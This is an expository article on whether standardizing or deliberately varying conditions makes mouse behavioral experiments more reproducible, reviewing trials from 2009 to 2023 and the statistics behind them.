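The psychologist Josef van der Staay and the pharmacologist Thomas Steckler took the opposite view in *Behavioural phenotyping of mouse mutants* (2001). They wrote that researchers build a model of what a mutation does by going back and forth between data and theory. They considered it "essential" to standardize breeding, housing and testing, both to make this process easier and to let laboratories compare their results. They also asked for test batteries flexible enough to suit each study, rather than one fixed set of tests for every laboratory.

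In 2002, the journal *Genes, Brain and Behavior* published Würbel's longer article, directly followed by a reply from van der Staay and Steckler. Their title, "The fallacy of behavioral phenotyping without standardisation", reversed his phrase.

The worry about abandoning standards is understandable. If one laboratory tests young mice in the morning and another tests old mice at night, nobody can say why their results differ. Careless variation can also spoil a comparison within one laboratory, for instance if most of the knockouts live in enriched cages and most of the controls in bare ones.

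Würbel's side answers by separating two meanings of "standardization." According to the BMJ blog post *Why standardisation threatens reproducibility* (2018), scientists introduced standardization to control confounding factors, and it became a problem when they began using it to eliminate biological variation among their animals. A laboratory can specify and record every condition and still use mice of two ages and two kinds of cage, as long as each group contains the same mixture. This answers the worry about confounding but only partly answers the worry about comparison, because two laboratories that both vary their conditions still need a common standard for which conditions to vary and by how much.

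Van der Staay, Arndt and Nordquist (2009) argue in *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* that it makes no sense to ask whether a result holds in the outside world until someone has shown that it is valid inside the laboratory. They accept that the usual ways of achieving this can reduce external validity by restricting the range of conditions. They propose testing generality afterwards, through replications that systematically vary the animals' age, sex, housing and test conditions, and they consider an effect robust if it survives these changes.

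Both sides therefore want conditions to vary, and they disagree mainly about when. Van der Staay and colleagues would begin with a tightly controlled experiment and vary the conditions in later ones, while Würbel would vary them from the start. Van der Staay's order is reasonable for a research program that has firm plans and money for the later experiments. But Voelkl and Würbel observe that funders and journal editors generally don't require an independent replication, so the first narrow result is often the only one, especially for knockouts. That makes Würbel's objection stronger for a single published experiment.

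### Sensitivity and the number of animals

The best argument for standardization is probably that it reduces the number of animals needed. If a strain difference is 0.5 in every laboratory, an experiment with 16 mice per strain has about a 29 percent chance of detecting it when σ = 1. Halving σ raises that chance to 81 percent.

These are the same percentages as in the cage example, where the true difference was 0.5 in half the laboratories and −0.5 in the other half. They match because a single laboratory with a true difference of 0.5 gets the same data in both cases. The 81 percent is a success if the difference is the same everywhere, but if it reverses with the cages, those results would mislead half of the other laboratories. No test on one laboratory's data can distinguish these situations, so the argument from sensitivity requires assuming that τ is small, which the experiment can't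 establish.

On the ethics of animal use, Voelkl and his co-authors reply that researchers should count the animals used across a whole research program. If an experiment uses few mice but yields a narrow result, other researchers must use more mice to find out whether the result holds elsewhere.

The formula supports them when τ is large. With τ at 0.5, no number of mice in one laboratory can reduce the typical error in estimating Δ below 0.5. Spreading 16 mice per strain over four laboratories, four in each, gives an error of √(0.25/4 + 2/16) = 0.43. So 32 mice in four laboratories would estimate the average difference more accurately than thousands in one, although four laboratories cost more to organize. With τ at 0.1, standardizing would be the better choice, because a single laboratory that halved its scatter would have an error of 0.20, while spreading the mice over four laboratories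 without reducing the scatter would give an error of 0.36.

Varying conditions inside one laboratory would be cheaper than recruiting three others, and researchers have since tested whether it works. Würbel told Katsnelson that it wouldn't require extra mice. A laboratory with 16 treated mice and 16 controls could divide each group among two ages and two kinds of cage, then compare treated mice with controls of the same age in the same kind of cage. Any effect that age or housing has on both groups alike would cancel out.

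He was more cautious twelve years later. In *Standardization fallacy*, Voelkl, Würbel and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that deliberate variation "may reduce power" and recommend balancing it against standardization. Comparing treated mice with controls in the same kind of cage removes shifts that both groups share, but not the noise that arises if the treatment works differently in different cages. A researcher who wants to measure how much the effect depends on the cage, rather than just average over cages, may need a larger experiment.

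In a commentary accompanying the 2009 paper, Richard Paylor of Baylor College of Medicine objected that researchers had no workable way to introduce variation into their experiments, although he agreed that they could never standardize everything. Even supporters of introducing variation admit that they can't say in advance which conditions to vary or how widely. In the cage example, a laboratory that varied the age of its mice but kept them all in enriched cages would have gained nothing.

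### Effects that hold only under some conditions

An effect that appears only under certain conditions can still be worth knowing. Enriched cages can overcome memory deficits in some knockout mice, perhaps by making nerve cells form new connections without the receptor the mice lack. Someone who looked only at the average across enriched and bare cages would miss this. Researchers working on a disease that affects only one sex also have good reason to study only that sex. Voelkl and his co-authors accept such exceptions, as well as strict standardization when earlier work has shown that the effect doesn't depend on the conditions in question.

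Standardized experiments, however, reveal such effects only by accident. A laboratory that keeps all its mice in bare cages will find the memory deficit, but someone has to compare the two kinds of cage to learn that the deficit depends on them. Voelkl and his co-authors mention that switching from open cages to individually ventilated ones altered the behavior of mice with a mutation related to schizophrenia but not that of three common inbred strains. A laboratory with only one kind of cage could not have found either result. The value of conditional effects is therefore a reason to vary conditions and analyze each one separately rather than settle for an average over a mixture.

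Würbel's view of the remaining cases is more debatable. *Housing matters* warns that standardization without systematic variation risks producing artifacts peculiar to one study. On this view, an effect is an artifact by definition if it appears in only one laboratory and nobody can explain why.

That goes too far, and it fits badly with the rest of his argument. An artifact is normally something the method of study produces, such as movement recorded by a broken sensor while a mouse is sitting still. But if behavior always depends on genes and surroundings together, the strain difference in Albany is just as real as the one in Edmonton. Voelkl and his co-authors say that living organisms have no pure treatment effect for standardization to uncover, and without one it's hard to say what the local effects are artifacts of.

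The definition also makes a result's status depend on what researchers know. Before researchers in Mogil's laboratory linked morphine's strength to the order of testing, two laboratories that disagreed about the dose would each have had an unexplained local result. Once those laboratories knew the cause, the same measurements would have been evidence about how mice affect their cage mates.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that nobody outside the laboratory can use an unexplained local effect, because they can't tell whether their own conditions produce it. Voelkl and Würbel come close to this position in 2021, when they write that a failed replication need not mean the original study was poor, since the second study may have tested a different part of the strain's norm of reaction. If researchers knew how the behavior depended on room temperature, for example, they could calculate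 what the second laboratory should find and judge the replication against that. Voelkl and Würbel admit that this will rarely be possible, because researchers who knew that much would have little need to run the experiment.

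## Varying conditions within one laboratory

Researchers rarely know how a behavior depends on age or cage size, but they can check whether a strain difference persists when a few such conditions change. Heterogenization means deliberately varying conditions within one experiment, in a balanced design. Würbel and his colleagues proposed it as an alternative to ever stricter standardization, and it needs only one laboratory. Whether it makes results hold in other laboratories depends on how much of the disagreement between laboratories comes from the conditions the experimenter varied.

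### Building the experiment

A factor is worth varying if laboratories differ in it, it isn't part of the research question, and it changes the difference between the strains. Age and cage enrichment are common choices. Time of day is another, since laboratories test at different times. Of the six laboratories in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, three tested mice during their active phase and three during their inactive phase. Suman and Lino de Oliveira (2022), in *Systematic heterogenisation to improve reproducibility in animal studies*, suggest varying sex or, in female-only experiments, the stage of the reproductive cycle.

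The experimenter then chooses levels for each factor, ideally covering the range found in other laboratories. In the six-laboratory study, the heterogenized mice were 8 or 16 weeks old at testing and lived with either a plastic shelter or climbing structures. The standardized mice were all 12 weeks old and had only nesting tissue.

Two ages and two kinds of cage gave four combinations, a 2×2 design. Each laboratory housed its 16 heterogenized mice of each strain four to a cage, and assigned one cage of each strain to each combination. The two cages with the same combination stood one above the other in the rack, so they shared much the same light, air and disturbance. Each pair formed a block, a set of animals that differ in strain but are otherwise as alike as possible.

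The table shows this layout with invented averages for seconds on the open arms of a maze.

| Block | Age at testing | Cage | Strain A | Strain B | A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 weeks | Shelter | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 weeks | Climbing structures | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 weeks | Shelter | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 weeks | Climbing structures | 50 | 40 | 10 |

This is about the smallest workable version of the design, with only one cage of each strain per combination of age and enrichment. If two mice in a cage fight and make all four anxious, the analysis can't distinguish that from an effect of the combination on that strain.

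### Why the analysis needs blocks

Blocks come from agricultural research, where soil varies across a field, so researchers grow every crop variety in each patch. In a report on BioEd Online, Joseph Garner of Purdue University, one of Würbel's coauthors, said "it's absolutely recognized that there is uncontrollable variation" in farm and human experiments. He thought only laboratory animal researchers held the "draconian idea" that they could control everything.

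To see the effect of blocks in the invented figures, suppose mice of the same strain in the same block have a standard deviation of 10 seconds. With 16 mice per strain, the standard error of the strain difference is √(2 × 10² ÷ 16), or 3.5 seconds. The observed difference of 10 seconds is 2.8 standard errors from zero, well above the threshold of about 2 for significance.

An analysis that ignores the blocks treats the differences between young and old mice, and between the two kinds of cage, as variation among individual mice. The standard deviation rises to about 15 seconds and the standard error to 5.4, so the same 10-second difference is only 1.9 standard errors from zero and no longer significant. Including the blocks requires estimating their averages, but this barely raises the threshold for significance.

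Varying conditions does more harm when they are not balanced across strains. If each mouse's age and cage were chosen at random, regardless of strain, one strain would usually end up with more young mice than the other, and the estimate of the strain difference would be less accurate. The experiment would need 36 mice per strain instead of 16 to compensate. Unbalanced variation therefore only adds noise, as defenders of standardization fear.

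Blocking removes only the shifts that both strains share. If the strain differences in the four blocks had been 25, 15, 5 and −5 seconds, the average would still be 10, but the difference would clearly depend on age or housing. In an analysis with one term for strain and one for block, like the one in the six-laboratory study, the average would be 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is significant. That analysis is reasonable for a claim about these four combinations of age and housing. For a claim about other ages and housing, the sample is only four differences. Their average is 1.5 standard errors from zero, and with so few values it would have to be 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant.

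### How much the chosen factors have to matter

The true strain difference in one laboratory departs from the average over all laboratories by an amount with variance τ². Suppose the factors that the experimenter varies are responsible for a share f of this variance, and everything else about the laboratory for the remaining 1 − f. If the experiment averages over k independent settings of those factors, their contribution shrinks to f/k, and the remaining variance is

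τ² × [(1 − f) + f/k]

The other part, 1 − f, does not change, because every mouse in the experiment still shares the same building, water and staff. With τ at 0.5 standard deviations, the typical remaining departure is as follows.

| | k = 1 (standardized) | k = 2 | k = 4 | Unlimited settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| f = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
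| f = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Choosing the right factors to vary matters far more than using many settings. Varying factors that account for half the variance, even with only two settings, works better than varying factors that account for a tenth of it with any number of settings.

In the earlier example, with 16 mice per strain and no true difference on average, about 26 percent of standardized laboratories would report that the strains differ. Using four settings would reduce that to 19 percent if f were 0.5, but only to 25 percent if f were 0.1. Nobody knows f in advance, and it probably varies by behavior.

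The formula assumes that the settings resemble a random draw from the conditions found across laboratories. Testing mice at 11 and 12 weeks hardly counts as two settings if other laboratories use mice aged 8 to 20 weeks. Very old mice would also be a poor choice if no other laboratory tests them, because they would add differences that don't contribute to the disagreement between laboratories.

A 2×2 design also has only two ages and two kinds of cage, so its four combinations aren't four independent settings. If age and enrichment act separately on the strain difference, the experiment averages each over two values, so k is effectively 2. With f at 0.5, the typical departure would then be 0.43 rather than 0.40.

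### Regrouped data and the first planned test

The first evidence came from a 2009 reanalysis in which Richter, Garner and Würbel regrouped mice from an experiment published in 2004 into imaginary experiments. The original researchers had tested whether enriched cages made test results more variable, and found that they did not. According to Katsnelson, the imaginary experiments using mice from uniform conditions differed significantly from one another, but those using mice from mixed conditions did not.

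Critics objected that the analysis was retrospective, which is a serious weakness. If the strain difference reverses with the type of cage, as in the earlier example, groups drawn from single cage types must disagree, and groups with an equal mix of cage types must agree apart from chance. Regrouping the data therefore shows that strain differences depended on conditions, but it can't show that a laboratory would have picked the right conditions beforehand. The reanalysis could also mix mice from three laboratories, which a researcher planning an experiment in one laboratory can't do.

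In *Systematic variation improves reproducibility of animal experiments*, Richter, Garner, Auer and colleagues (2010) ran a planned test comparing standardized and heterogenized designs across four independent replicate experiments. The heterogenized design varied only two factors, yet the strain differences were almost perfectly reproducible from one replicate to the next.

Their measure of reproducibility was an F-ratio, calculated separately for 36 behavioral measures. It compares how much the strain difference changed between replicates with the scatter among individual mice:

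F = (variance due to the changing strain difference + residual variance) ÷ residual variance

Ideally, F is 1 if the strain difference is the same in every replicate, and grows as the replicates disagree more. Richter and colleagues then tested whether the 36 F-ratios were lower in the heterogenized design.

In 2013 a group of behavioral biologists challenged this last step because the comparison treated the 36 measures as independent. All the measures came from three behavioral tests, and a mouse exploring the edge of an arena can't also be exploring the center. Mice also tend to be consistently bold or timid across tests. When the critics grouped related measures and compared the designs again, they found no detectable difference in reproducibility. Würbel, Richter and Garner replied to the reanalyses the same year.

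The critics' result makes the 2010 experiment much weaker support for heterogenization than "almost perfect" suggests. It doesn't show that heterogenization failed, because a comparison with only a few independent measures could easily miss a real improvement.

### Testing at different times of day

Richter (2017), in *Systematic heterogenization for better reproducibility in animal experimentation*, acknowledged that it was still unclear how to put the idea into practice feasibly and effectively. Her department in Münster then ran two experiments, the first varying the time of day and the second the time of year.

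In *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data*, Bodden, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues (2019) tested 24 female C57BL/6J and 24 female DBA/2N mice. The mice lived in same-strain cages of three. One mouse from each cage took all its tests in the morning (8:15 to 8:45), one around noon (10:45 to 11:15) and one in the afternoon (4:30 to 5:00). The team tested each mouse on the same day and in the same time window as a mouse of the other strain from the neighboring cage. Cage and day therefore couldn't explain a difference between the time windows.

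The difference between the strains depended on the time of day for several measures from the elevated plus maze, the open field and the light–dark box. DBA/2N mice appeared more anxious and explored less than C57BL/6J mice in the morning, at noon or both, but the two strains did not differ in the afternoon. In a small labyrinth, where mice had to find their way back to their home cage, the strains differed significantly only in the morning.

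A laboratory that always tested in the afternoon would have concluded that these two strains are equally anxious, and it could not easily have anticipated the mistake. The lights went off at 9:00, so the morning mice were in their resting phase and the other two groups were in their active phase, but neither the light nor the mice's activity in their home cages predicted when the strains would differ.

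Bodden and colleagues then regrouped the same data. Each standardized "experiment" consisted of eight mice per strain from one time window (one mouse had died), and each heterogenized experiment combined mice from two windows. Across 20 behavioral measures, the F-ratios were lower in the heterogenized design (P = 0.001).

This simulation is weaker evidence than the interactions with time of day. The simulated experiments differed systematically only in the hour (f = 1 in the formula), so varying the hour was bound to help. There were also only three time windows, so any two experiments that each combined two windows shared at least one. If each combined experiment drew equally on its two windows, the variance of the true strain difference between experiments must fall to a quarter, whereas using two times chosen at random from a wide range would only halve it.

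The F-ratio can also fall when agreement hasn't improved. Time of day shifted the scores of both strains on some measures. In the standardized experiments these shifts occurred between experiments, but in the mixed ones they occurred within each experiment and added to the scatter among mice, because the model had no term for time. With the invented figures from the 2×2 example, ignoring the blocks would lower an F-ratio of 3 to about 1.3 with no change in the strain differences.

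The P value has the same weakness as in 2010. The mice took five tests, and if the measures within each test mostly rise and fall together, there are closer to five independent results than 20. With five results, the smallest P value this kind of comparison can produce is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03, and reaching 0.001 would take ten.

### Small batches run weeks apart

von Kortzfleisch, Karp and colleagues (2020), in *Improving reproducibility in animal research by splitting the study population into several 'mini-experiments'*, planned their replicates in advance. Instead of choosing a factor such as age, they split an experiment into three small batches, spread over different times of the year. Noise, season, deliveries and staff change over the weeks whether anyone wants them to or not, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess which of these matters.

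They compared male mice of four strains: C57BL/6J, DBA/2N, BALB/cN and B6D2F1N, a cross between C57BL/6 and DBA/2. Over a year and a half, they ran four conventional experiments and four batch experiments. Each experiment had nine mice per strain, except that two mice died before testing began. A conventional experiment tested all nine at once, while a batch experiment tested three at a time. Each conventional experiment ran alongside one of the batches, so that an unusual month couldn't affect only one of the designs.

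The team treated each batch as a block in the analysis. For 16 measures of behavior and physiology, they examined whether the strain difference stayed the same across the four experiments of each design. They also pooled all the experiments to estimate the overall strain difference, then checked how often an experiment's 95 percent confidence interval included that estimate and how often its result matched the pooled result in statistical significance.

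The table gives the one-tailed P values for an advantage of the batch design.

| Strains compared | Strain difference more consistent | Interval includes overall difference more often | Same verdict on significance more often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C57BL/6J and DBA/2N | 0.047 | 0.012 | 0.03 |
| C57BL/6J and B6D2F1N | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| BALB/cN and B6D2F1N | 0.003 | Not significant | Not significant |
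| The other three pairs | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

The last column is the most convincing. Noisy data can improve the first two scores without making the results any better, because noise makes an interaction harder to detect and widens the confidence intervals. But noisy experiments also miss real differences, so noise is less likely to improve agreement on significance.

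von Kortzfleisch and colleagues describe this as an improvement in about half of the comparisons. For the pairs that did not improve, they point out that both designs already gave fairly consistent results, which left little room for an advantage. That is plausible, but the six comparisons come from only four strains. Both pairs that improved on every criterion include C57BL/6J, so one strain that happened to behave unusually in a single conventional experiment could account for much of the result.

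The strain difference varied significantly between experiments in only four of 96 tests (16 measures for six pairs), and all four were in the conventional design. In two of these cases, both involving a stress hormone, two conventional experiments gave estimates in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. But chance alone could produce up to about five significant results in 96 tests at the 5 percent level, and the team presents this part of the comparison only as a description.

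Splitting an experiment into batches is convenient for some laboratories. Knockout mice often breed slowly, so they become available a few at a time anyway, and slow learning tasks are easier to run with fewer mice per day. The main drawback is the extra time. *Challenging current scientific practice* (2024) proposes combining the batches with Bayesian statistics, which update an estimate as data arrive, so that researchers could stop between batches once they had learned enough. This might reduce the number of animals used, although researchers would need training in the method and some experiments would take longer.

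### Repeats in one laboratory and results in another

The planned tests of 2010 and 2020 both compared replicates within a single laboratory, where f is likely to be high. Experiments in the same rooms differ mainly in things that change over time, which batches sample. Experiments in different laboratories also differ in building, water, food and people. The batch study didn't even sample all the differences that can arise within one laboratory, because the same experienced person ran every test except the nest scoring.

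Suppose τ between laboratories is 0.5, and conditions that change over the weeks account for a fifth of τ². If one laboratory ran conventional experiments months apart, the true strain difference would vary between them with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.25), or 0.22. Splitting each experiment into three batches would reduce this to 0.13. That would remove two-thirds of the variance and look like a clear success, but the same three batches would reduce the standard deviation between laboratories only from 0.50 to 0.47.

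Voelkl, Altman and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducibility of animal research in light of biological variation*, recommended heterogenization in place of rigorous standardization after an expert meeting in Switzerland in March 2019. The single-laboratory experiments give that advice some support when the aim is a result that the same laboratory could reproduce a year later. They can't establish that another laboratory would reproduce it, which both Münster papers list as an open question. The German Research Foundation (DFG), which funded the Münster project, acknowledges in its summary, *Never replicate a successful experiment?*, that simple and effective strategies are probably much harder to achieve across laboratories than the researchers had thought.

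## Tests of deliberate variation across separate laboratories

At least three trials have compared standardized and heterogenized experiments across separate laboratories. The 2011 trial varied the age and cages of the mice, the 2022 trial varied the person who tested them, and the 2023 trial varied the breeder. The first found a slight improvement in reproducibility at best, and the other two found none. A 2018 simulation gave a much more favorable result, but it spread each experiment over several laboratories instead of varying conditions within one.

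### Age and cages in six laboratories

Varying age and cage enrichment had seemed to work almost perfectly in the single-laboratory experiment of 2010. In 2011, *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* tested the same two factors in six laboratories, in Giessen, Münster, Munich, Mannheim, Utrecht and Zürich. Each laboratory ordered 64 female mice, half C57BL/6 and half DBA/2, for a total of 384. It then compared the strains in a standardized experiment and a heterogenized one, each with 16 mice per strain.

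The laboratories used the same supplier, test order and arrangement of cages in the rack. Most other conditions followed local habits. For example, the zero maze was lit at 20 lux in Zürich and 220 lux in Münster. The Munich laboratory tested mice in the room where they lived, while the Münster laboratory carried them about 30 meters to another room.

The team calculated the F-ratio of the strain-by-laboratory interaction, which would ideally be 1, for each of 29 measures from five tests. The F-ratios were lower in the heterogenized design (P = 0.049). When the analysis also included the blocks of paired cages, the improvement was smaller and no longer significant (P = 0.076). The team concluded that part of the apparent benefit came from cage position rather than from age or enrichment.

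The laboratories still disagreed a great deal under both designs. The interaction between strain and laboratory was significant for 24 of the 29 measures in each. One test placed a pine cone in an arena that the mice already knew. In Giessen, DBA/2 mice explored the cone for much longer than C57BL/6 mice did, but in Zürich they explored it for less time. This reversal occurred in the heterogenized design, so the two laboratories reached opposite conclusions even though both had varied age and cages.

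Averaging the published F-ratios separately for the pine-cone measures and the rest shows where the improvement came from:

| Measures | Average F-ratio, standardized | Average F-ratio, heterogenized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 29 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Six measures of exploring the pine cone | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| The other 23 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Almost all of the gain came from six measures, which record time, distance and visits in two circles, one inside the other, around the same pine cone. They are nearly six versions of one measurement. These six were singled out after the fact, so the split can't prove that the other measures gained nothing. But it makes the P value of 0.049 hard to rely on, because the calculation treats the measures as independent, as it did in 2010.

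The F-ratios can also be turned into an estimate of τ. With two strains and 16 mice per strain,

τ² ÷ (variance among mice) = (F − 1) ÷ 8

so an average F-ratio of 6.3 corresponds to a τ of about 0.8 standard deviations, and 4.8 to about 0.7. Even this small drop partly reflects a larger denominator. Mixing ages and cages made the mice within a laboratory more variable on 23 of the 29 measures in DBA/2 mice and on 18 in C57BL/6 mice.

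Varying age and enrichment was unlikely to help much in this design. Both factors were the same in all six standardized experiments, so neither could have caused their disagreement. In ordinary research, one laboratory might test mice at 8 weeks and another at 16, and testing a mixture of ages in both would bring their results closer. The trial tested a more ambitious idea, that varying age and enrichment would make the mice diverse enough for their average result to stay similar despite differences in light, food and staff as well. That could work only if, for instance, age changed how the two strains reacted to bright light.

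The team's other explanations were that age and enrichment might be poor factors to vary, that the levels of each might have been too similar, or that three weeks in the cages might have been too short. The team suggested varying the conditions of the test itself, such as lighting, background noise and time of day, because these affect the mouse more immediately.

### One experimenter or three

The people who test the mice nearly always differ between laboratories. *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?* (von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared experiments run by one person with experiments shared among three. Each of the three laboratories, in Bern, Münster and Osnabrück, had four experimenters. Each experimenter was meant to test 12 C57BL/6J and 12 DBA/2N females, although two in Osnabrück tested slightly fewer.

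The team built both designs from these data. In each laboratory, the standardized experiment used all the mice tested by one randomly chosen experimenter, and the heterogenized experiment used four mice per strain from each of the other three experimenters. Because everyone tested a full set of mice, none of the experimenters knew which design their results would go into. They worked one after another, so the heterogenized experiments combined different batches as well as different people. Splitting an experiment into batches had already helped within one laboratory.

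Of 20 measures, the team kept ten that did not correlate strongly with one another, which avoids much of the problem with the 2011 analysis. The strain differences were not significantly more consistent in the heterogenized design (P = 0.31). Its results also did not significantly more often have confidence intervals that included the overall strain difference (P = 0.39) or agree with the overall result on whether that difference was significant (P = 0.14). The team then tried ten other ways of assigning experimenters to the designs, in case the first had been unlucky, and only one significantly improved consistency.

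All three laboratories found that C57BL/6J mice spent more time than DBA/2N mice in the light half of a light–dark box. Their results for rearing (standing on the hind legs) conflicted in both designs. C57BL/6J mice reared less often than DBA/2N mice in Bern, more often in Osnabrück, and about equally often in Münster.

Von Kortzfleisch and colleagues used the data from all 12 experimenters to estimate how much each factor contributed to the variation in each measure. The median across the ten measures was 25 percent for the laboratory, 5 percent for the experimenter, and 47 percent for differences between individual mice that none of the recorded factors explained. These medians need not add up to 100 percent because each was calculated separately. The laboratory and experimenter figures include both shifts in all scores and changes in the difference between strains, so the strain-by-laboratory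 interaction alone is smaller than 25 percent. The estimates are very uncertain because there were only three laboratories. For one measure, the laboratory accounted for 64 percent of the variation, with a confidence interval from 5 to 100 percent. Still, the laboratory accounted for more of the variation than the experimenter in nine of the ten measures.

The 5 percent is far below the 34 percent that two experimenters accounted for in Mogil's pain laboratory. One reason may be that someone has to restrain the mouse in the tail test, whereas mice explored alone in most of the 2022 tests. Those mice had also met their experimenter at least three times before the first test. Using several experimenters might therefore help more in studies with a lot of handling, as the team suggests.

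In a commentary on the trial, Suman and Lino de Oliveira called the low figure counterintuitive. They suggested that the females' reproductive cycle might account for some of the large unexplained share, and that future studies could vary the cycle phase deliberately. This seems unlikely to bring laboratories' results closer together, because each laboratory probably already tests females in a mixture of phases unless someone synchronizes them.

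### One breeder or five

The 2022 rearing experiment found that mice from different animal facilities still differed after weeks in the same place. In *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues (2023) tested whether a laboratory could use such differences to make its results more replicable, by buying mice from several breeders.

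Six laboratories in Bern and Zürich took part. For the standardized design, each laboratory ordered 24 male C57BL/6J mice from one commercial breeding site, and no two laboratories used the same site. For the heterogenized design, each laboratory ordered six mice from each of the other five sites. After the mice had settled in for 12 days, one experimenter, who traveled to all six laboratories, tested them on identical elevated plus mazes and later weighed them and took blood. These procedures produced 14 measures, three of which described behavior on the maze.

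The trial used a single strain and no treatment, so it could measure only shifts in scores, which correspond to laboratory effects, and not interactions with strain or treatment. Mixing breeders might still matter in a drug study if mice from different breeders respond differently to the drug.

The shifts were equally large in both designs. On average, the laboratory accounted for 15.3 percent of the variation in both the standardized and the heterogenized groups. Mixing breeders also hardly made the mice more varied. Across 14 measures in six laboratories, the heterogenized group had a higher variance than the standardized group in 45 of the 84 comparisons and a lower one in 39. One difference was significant, when chance alone would produce about four.

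Across all measures combined, the laboratory explained 11.2 percent of the variance, the breeding site 4.0 percent, and their interaction 11.4 percent. When Jaric and colleagues used a mouse's measurements to guess its laboratory and breeding site, they got the laboratory right in 66 percent of cases and the breeding site in 41 percent, whereas chance would give 17 percent for either.

A good part of the 11.4 percent for the interaction is probably chance. If mice from one breeder really did unusually well or badly in particular laboratories, a group from five breeders should have averaged out much of that effect, and the heterogenized design should have outperformed the standardized one. Most combinations of laboratory and breeder also contained only six mice in three cages, and the interaction had five times as many degrees of freedom as either factor alone, so it could pick up more random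 differences.

Breeding sites may have mattered less than the rearing facilities in the 2022 study because they were more alike. The six sites belonged to three companies with strict procedures, while the earlier facilities belonged to research institutions with their own practices. The laboratory had a clear effect after less than two weeks, even though the same person tested the mice with the same equipment. The team suspects that differences in ventilation, cages, enrichment and daily care were responsible. Laboratory effects would normally be larger in ordinary research, where the experimenter and the maze also differ.

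### Why the varied factors changed so little

Varying a factor can remove only the part of the disagreement that the factor causes (the share f in the earlier formula). In all three trials this part was small.

In the 2011 study, age and enrichment were the same in every standardized experiment, so they did not directly cause any of the disagreement. In the 2022 study, the median share of variance was 5 percent for the experimenter and 25 percent for the laboratory. If those proportions also applied to the strain differences, experimenters would account for about a sixth of the variance between standardized experiments. Averaging over three experimenters would remove 11 percent of that variance and reduce the typical departure by only about 6 percent. In the 2023 study, the breeding site explained 4.0 percent of the variance and the laboratory 11.2 percent. Leaving the interaction aside,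 even removing the effect of the breeding site would have cut the variance between laboratories by only about a quarter.

Trials with three or six laboratories could easily miss improvements of that size, so their results don't rule out a small benefit, though they make a large one unlikely for these particular factors.

A better factor to vary may exist, but if laboratories' results differ because of many small causes, varying any one cause will reduce the differences only slightly. Moving part of the experiment to another laboratory changes all of the causes at once, including the ones nobody has identified. For this reason, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues call the laboratory an "umbrella factor."

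### The same animals spread over several laboratories

Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, estimated what such a move would achieve from other researchers' published results, without using new animals. Their main example was hypothermia, the cooling of an animal after a stroke to limit the volume of brain tissue that dies. Fifty rodent studies had measured this effect. On average, cooling reduced the volume of dead tissue by 47.8 percent, which the team treated as the true effect.

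To simulate an experiment in one laboratory, the team picked one of the 50 studies at random. It drew 12 values for untreated animals from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation that the study had reported, and 12 values for cooled animals in the same way. From these 24 values it calculated the effect of cooling and a 95 percent confidence interval. To simulate an experiment in two laboratories, it picked two studies and drew half of the 24 values from each. The team repeated each procedure 100,000 times.

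It judged the designs mainly by coverage probability, the probability that an experiment's 95 percent confidence interval includes the true effect. This would be 0.95 if the interval properly accounted for every source of error.

| Laboratories sharing 24 animals | Coverage probability | Experiments that found no significant effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.48 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 13% |
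| 4 | 0.87 | 13% |

A single laboratory usually detected that cooling helped, but its confidence interval missed the average effect more than half the time. The share of intervals that included this effect rose most when a second laboratory was added. The team repeated the analysis for 12 other treatments of stroke, heart attack and breast cancer, using 440 studies in all, and the share rose with the number of laboratories for every treatment.

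Coverage rises for two reasons. The estimates improve, because an unusually high result in one laboratory and an unusually low one in another partly cancel out. The intervals also widen, because the analysis had no term for a treatment that works better in one laboratory than in another, and so counted such differences as scatter among the animals. The wider intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but they don't make the estimates better, and in principle uselessly wide intervals would give full coverage. The team therefore also counted how often an interval included the true effect and excluded zero, and this too increased substantially in almost all cases.

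Using more animals in one laboratory lowered coverage, because a larger sample narrows the interval but leaves τ unchanged. On average, the larger studies' estimates are slightly closer to the right answer, so Voelkl and colleagues' description of these studies as less accurate is true only of their intervals. In the earlier example of two strains, with τ at 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 among mice and 16 mice per strain, spreading the same number of mice over four laboratories instead of one would raise coverage from 74 to 89 percent.

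The advantage of using several laboratories does not extend to very small experiments. With 12 animals in total, 30 percent of experiments in one laboratory missed the effect of cooling, compared with 36 percent of experiments spread across three. As a rule of thumb, the team recommends using several laboratories if the same number of animals in one laboratory would have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

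### What the simulation assumes

The simulation draws its laboratories from a pool of published studies and treats the average of those same studies as the "true" effect. The average of several random draws must, on the whole, be closer to the pool's average than a single draw is, so the simulation was bound to show an improvement. The useful finding is the size of that improvement, which depends on how much the published studies disagree.

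The studies' results differed a lot, with a median I² of 85 percent across the 13 treatments. But the studies also differed in strain, experimental procedure and sometimes species, as well as in location. Adding a laboratory to the simulation could therefore mean adding another strain or species. In *Reproducible preclinical research*, a commentary published with the simulation, Karp (2018) warned that laboratories with a harmonized protocol might gain less.

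In the two-strain example, if τ were 0.2 instead of 0.5, going from one laboratory to four would raise coverage only from 91 to 94 percent. But τ can still be around 0.5 among harmonized laboratories, as it was for some comparisons in the German housing study.

The studies may also share errors. For instance, studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published, which inflates the average effect in the literature. Using four laboratories would then give a more reliable estimate of that inflated average. Voelkl and colleagues acknowledge that such bias may exist, but say there is no evidence that correcting it would reduce the variation between studies. If so, the comparison between one laboratory and several still holds, but 47.8 percent may overstate the true effect of cooling.

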